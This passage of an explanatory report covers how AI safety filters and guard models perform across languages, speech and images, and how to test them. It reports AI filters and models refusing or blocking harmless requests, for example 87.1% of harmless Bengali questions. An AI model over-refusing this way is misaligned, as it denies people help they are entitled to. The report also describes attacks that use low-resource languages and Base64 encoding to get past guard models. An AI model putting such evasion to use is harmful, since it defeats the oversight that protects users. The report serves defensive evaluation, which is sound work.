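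The two filters in the example also differ in strictness, so comparing them exaggerates both the benefit of translation and the false alarms it must cause. The untranslated filter might catch more than 60 harmful requests if the developer let it block 4% of harmless ones. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) focuses on detection at a false-alarm rate of 1% or less, because a much higher rate would be unworkable in a live service. If the developer made the translated filter less strict, so that it blocked only 99 harmless requests, and it still caught 70 harmful ones, translation would stop ten more harmful requests without adding false alarms.

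A better translator could reduce both kinds of error. A literal translation can make an idiom sound like a threat, and a vague one can hide the word that made a request harmful. Suppose better translation let the filter catch 90 harmful requests and block 150 harmless ones. The filter would block fewer than two extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one it caught, compared with no translation. Even with perfect translation, the filter would still make the mistakes it makes in English.

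Translation helps least in the languages where people need it most. In the Meta study, its advantage grew with the amount of text available in a language and the quality of the translator, so the researchers warn that translation could widen the gap between well-served and badly served languages.

Some translators also refuse to translate harmful text. *CultureGuard* used Google's translation service partly because it does not. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), a review of safety tests, describes a team that found ChatGPT sometimes altered unsafe answers while translating them. An altered translation is more dangerous than a refusal because it may look harmless to the filter while the model receives the harmful original. A service can treat a refusal as a reason to check the request again.

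Translation is even harder to handle when a filter has to judge an agent's actions as well as a message. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guard models that approve or block an agent's next step. They translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the actions unchanged. Any change in the verdict beyond ordinary random variation therefore came from the language.

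Open-weight guard models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block harmless actions more often, by up to 5 percentage points. All the guard models that missed significantly more attacks had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the worst missed 7.4 points more in Amharic than in English. Changes for individual requests were sometimes much larger than these averages. After the researchers translated one request for a Paris hotel into Turkish, a guard model went from blocking 12% of the steps to blocking 92%.

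Some guard models may have reacted to the mismatch between the translated request and the agent's English notes. Translating the request back into English before the check might remove the mismatch, but the researchers did not test this. If a real agent took notes in Turkish, translating only the request would create a new mismatch.

The strongest models barely changed their verdicts, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate, also gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the user's request. It could evidently judge these actions from the rest of the record, so the test does not show how well it understands a request in Amharic.

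### Detecting harm in shared representations

Translation may be unnecessary if a model already represents a request in much the same way in every language. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built a filter on this idea. (They also published the method under the name MULTIGUARD.)

They first looked for the layer of a model where language matters least. They gave Llama 3.3 70B sentences in English along with their translations, recorded the activations at every layer, and calculated a score for each:

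layer score = average similarity of translated pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs

A high score means that a sentence and its translation produce similar activations while sentences with different meanings do not. The score subtracts the similarity of unrelated pairs because a layer that represented every sentence alike would otherwise score well. For natural languages, the score peaked at layer 57 of 81.

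The researchers then trained a small classifier to label requests harmful or harmless from the activations at that layer. They translated 2,800 English examples into other languages and into codes such as Base64, and trained the classifier on about half of the 73 languages and codes. They repeated the procedure for images and speech with models that accept those media, using pictures paired with captions and recordings paired with transcripts instead of translated pairs.

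Accuracy averaged 86.2% across 53 natural languages, 73.1% across 20 codes, 88.3% for images and 93.1% for speech. On four test sets, the layer chosen by its score averaged 73.4%, compared with 59.1% to 68.3% for three other layers.

The filter is also fast, because the model computes the activations anyway. It checked a test set in 0.04 seconds, while the next fastest filter took 4.85 seconds. A service with little money could therefore afford to check every request.

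But most of the language tests contain only harmful prompts, so "accuracy" there means the share that the filter caught, and a filter that flagged everything would score 100%. On the four text sets that also contain harmless text, OmniGuard was right only 69% to 77% of the time. PolyGuard, an existing multilingual guard model, was one to three points more accurate on each. OmniGuard's higher overall average thus comes from the tests that cannot measure over-refusal. The main results do not include separate false-alarm rates.

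*SingGuard* (2026) describes the opposite distortion in other guard models, which seldom flagged non-English prompts. Accuracy alone can hide either error. These models missed many harmful prompts, but flagging so little made their accuracy look respectable on mixed test sets.

OmniGuard also fails when the underlying model does not correctly interpret the input. It caught 0.4% of harmful requests hidden as Base64 in an image, but nearly all of those that were only rotated or mirrored. The speech tests may also overstate how well the method works, because a speech synthesiser produced the training recordings and many of the test recordings. None of these synthetic recordings had the accents or impairments of real callers.

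Only someone with access to a model's activations can use this method. The developer of a closed model can build such a filter, as Anthropic has with its probes, but a charity that uses the model through an API cannot and would need a separate guard model. One option that accepts text, images, video and audio is also called *OmniGuard* (2025), but it comes from a different project. This guard model has 3 or 7 billion parameters, so it needs more computing power than a small classifier.

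### Training for each channel

Training the model itself can give protection that remains when a filter fails. But each round of training can also change how the model handles harmless requests, so developers need to measure both the protection and this change after every round.

*How I Aligned Your Model* shows how much can change between training stages. The researchers first trained models on example refusals and helpful answers in many languages, then trained each model to prefer the better of its own answers. The table shows how often three of the models refused harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones.

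| Model | Before | After the example answers | After the preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

Training on the example answers made all three models refuse more harmless requests. The preference training that followed reversed this completely for Apertus, almost completely for Llama, and only partly for Olmo.

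Training separately for every channel also becomes impractical as channels combine. A service with 50 languages and three kinds of input has 150 combinations, before counting dialects, mixed languages and accents. Training in one combination may protect another, but the developer has to test this, because even closely related inputs can have different effects. In the study by Roh and colleagues, recordings and their transcripts affected Audio Flamingo 3 differently.

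### Limiting what a weak channel can do

A developer can also limit the damage from failures it cannot yet prevent. If an agent's filter works poorly in Swahili, the agent could still search for trains and fill in a booking form but ask the user before paying. A phone service could answer questions about common medicines but leave questions about individual doses to a pharmacist. Such limits remove some of the ways an answer can cause harm, although they do not make the answers themselves safer.

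Limiting a risky action is better than limiting a group of people. Banning agents from acting on requests in Swahili would exclude Swahili speakers from harmless services. The ban would also depend on language-identification software, which might misclassify a message that mixes Swahili and English. Requiring confirmation for every large payment treats all users alike and delays English speakers by only a few seconds.

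These limits are less useful when the text itself is dangerous, as with instructions for a weapon, which a person can follow without an agent. On such subjects, the developer may have to refuse requests from a poorly protected channel or send them to a less capable model, and accept that some legitimate researchers will lose help in their own language.

### Testing for parity before release

A developer should find these problems before the public does. The basic test measures the parity gap on matched requests. Translations and recordings must preserve what makes each request harmful or harmless; otherwise, the comparison will measure the quality of the test materials.

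People who know the channel should therefore check the materials. Mustafa and Wu describe a method combining machine translation, rewriting by a language model and human corrections that reduced the share of faulty translations from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. For *AfriGuard*, reviewers also checked that translated answers to unsafe requests were still refusals and that answers to safe requests were still helpful. Native speakers should also write some of the prompts, and speech tests need recordings of people with different accents and impairments.

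The Frontier Model Forum brief, which concerns weapons of mass destruction and advanced hacking, adds that the people who design and grade the tests must understand the chemistry, biology or software involved as well as being fluent in the language. They should ask whether an answer helps someone more than a web search in the same language would. The brief also warns that translators and translation services can leak dangerous test material, so a developer cannot choose a supplier on price alone.

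The test also checks comprehension. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, a model readily reproduced song lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Counting this failure as protection against copyright violations would have rewarded the model for its poor Yoruba.

Graders should therefore record misunderstood and garbled answers separately from refusals, as in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026). That study gave models harmful requests and web pages in different languages. Closed models refused for safety reasons 49.1% of the time with English pages and 43.2% with translated ones, but another 9.0% of answers about translated pages mentioned language difficulties. Counting those answers as refusals could have made translated pages appear safer than English ones. The opposite mistake is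 also possible, because a lower refusal rate does not by itself prove that a model gave unsafe help (*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, 2026).

The test also needs harmless requests, which researchers often leave out. Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only five measured over-refusal systematically. In one of the five, filters that block statistically unusual text stopped 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of those that mixed languages. A developer who tested only harmful prompts might have rated those filters highly.

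The review also covered ten benchmarks of general ability, and 34 of the 37 works tested only text. Among the safety benchmarks, 18 did not account for dialects or mixed languages, although millions of people write that way every day. The exact counts depend partly on judgement. When the second author independently scored 12 of the benchmarks, 51% of the scores matched exactly and 92% were within one point.

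Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, show how measuring only one kind of error can reverse a conclusion. They tested five open systems on hate speech in 11 languages. One guard model wrongly flagged 19.9% of harmless messages in Hindi written with Latin letters, its lowest rate in any language, so Hindi speakers might seem to be the best served. But it missed 77.1% of the hateful messages that contained no slurs or insults, compared with 8.6% in English. (Two of the authors work for a company that builds such systems.)

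### Setting a limit on the worst channel

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to report test results by language, dialect and type of harm instead of combining them into one score, and to check automated graders against human graders in each language. But its brief sets no maximum failure rate, so someone still has to decide whether the results are good enough.

A limit on the average failure rate would offer little protection. The hypothetical service with a failure rate of 20% on its text-message line had an average of 1.7%, so it would pass a limit of 2%. Applying the same limit to the worst channel would stop the release, or at least the release of that line.

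An average can also hide a high over-refusal rate in one language. In the study by Aziz and colleagues, the over-refusal rate before any repair averaged 9.9% across the six least-supported languages, but 6.5% when Yoruba is left out. The rate in Yoruba must therefore have been about 27%, far above the average.

A limit on the parity gap is also not enough. In the tests for *SEALGuard*, a small version of Llama Guard detected about 45% of unsafe prompts both in English and in Southeast Asian languages. It had almost no gap but missed more than half of the unsafe prompts. The developer needs an absolute limit on each kind of error in every channel.

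Small tests can make channels look unequal by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with the same true error rate of 10% and 100 test cases each. On average, the best and worst languages appeared 9.2 percentage points apart. With 400 cases each, the apparent gap was 4.6 points. They estimate that a tester needs about 200 cases per language to detect a language that is 10 points worse than the others, and about 800 to detect a difference of 5 points. The tester needs that many cases for harmful requests and the same number again for harmless ones.

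A test can also be too small to prove that a channel is safe. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 300 harmful prompts, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. That result is enough to approve a release for most subjects, but not for weapons that could kill thousands of people.

Because developers cannot test every language this thoroughly, the Frontier Model Forum proposes tiers. High-priority languages would get the fullest coverage, others a basic level, and less-supported languages at least a safety floor. It recommends testing jailbreaks in a broader set of languages, since attackers can use one that few customers speak. Tiers are a sensible way to ration experts' time, but the value of the floor depends on how high it is set, and the industry has not yet published a figure.

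### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

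Companies that sign the chapter *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognise that they will often have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art. If thorough testing in many languages becomes normal practice, this wording might come to require it. The chapter also calls for evaluations in the media relevant to a risk, such as images or speech. But it does not appear to list languages that developers must test, or to limit how much weaker safeguards may be in one language than in another.

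The chapter covers models, not the products other companies build with them, although developers have to consider how others may use a model. A small firm whose phone service runs without a filter would therefore have no duties under it. The chapter also mainly covers large-scale dangers, such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, so a chatbot that recommends a toxic local remedy in Hausa would probably fall outside it.

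Accessibility law has a different gap. The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, covers many consumer services, including online shops and banks. It generally requires them to provide information through more than one sense, so a shop's chatbot would probably have to work with a screen reader. The AI Act separately requires high-risk AI systems to meet EU accessibility rules. None of these rules clearly requires a chatbot's safeguards to work as well in speech as in text.

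Accessibility law also protects people with disabilities, not speakers of particular languages, so a company could make an English-only chatbot fully accessible and have no duty under that law to offer it in Polish. In the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, developers recognised the need for better evaluations in under-represented languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Recognising that need does not commit them to protecting users equally in every language.

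### Whether to delay a weak channel

A developer that finds a weak channel before release can delay the release until the channel is safer. The case for delay is strong when the channel would give attackers a new opportunity. For example, a new voice service with poor safeguards could let attackers target any of a company's customers, including those who never use the service. Delay also avoids a harder decision later, because withdrawing a channel hurts people who have come to depend on it.

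The counterargument is that delay also harms people, although nobody records the answers they did not get. Suppose the text-message line in the hypothetical service receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and gives unsafe answers to two of those 10. Closing the line would prevent the two unsafe answers but leave 9,990 harmless requests unanswered, many of them from people who cannot use the website.

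This calculation changes if attackers discover the line. If they send another 1,000 harmful requests, they will get about 200 unsafe answers. The case for closing the line then depends on what those answers contain. Two hundred rude jokes would not justify it, but even one useful set of instructions for a biological weapon could. The developer might instead keep the line open and block only the most dangerous subjects.

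Delay is also easier for some channels than for others. A company can postpone a voice service or camera glasses, but a model learns some Hausa in pretraining and will answer in it whether or not the company lists the language as supported. To prevent this, the company would have to detect and refuse messages in Hausa, and would probably refuse some in related or mixed languages as well. For most languages, then, the company can only choose whether to protect the people who already use them.

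Releasing a channel in stages avoids some of the harm on both sides. As with Be My AI, early testers can report problems before most users have the tool. A voice service could start with ordinary information and add payments or medical advice after it passes tests for those uses. The testers should include people who depend on the channel, and the company should pay them.

If a company does delay, it should publish the failure rate the channel must reach and a date for the next test. Waiting for better models may not be enough. When Sabadin and colleagues compared a small guard model with two larger ones, the larger ones were much better at separating hateful from harmless messages in nine languages, but they remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.
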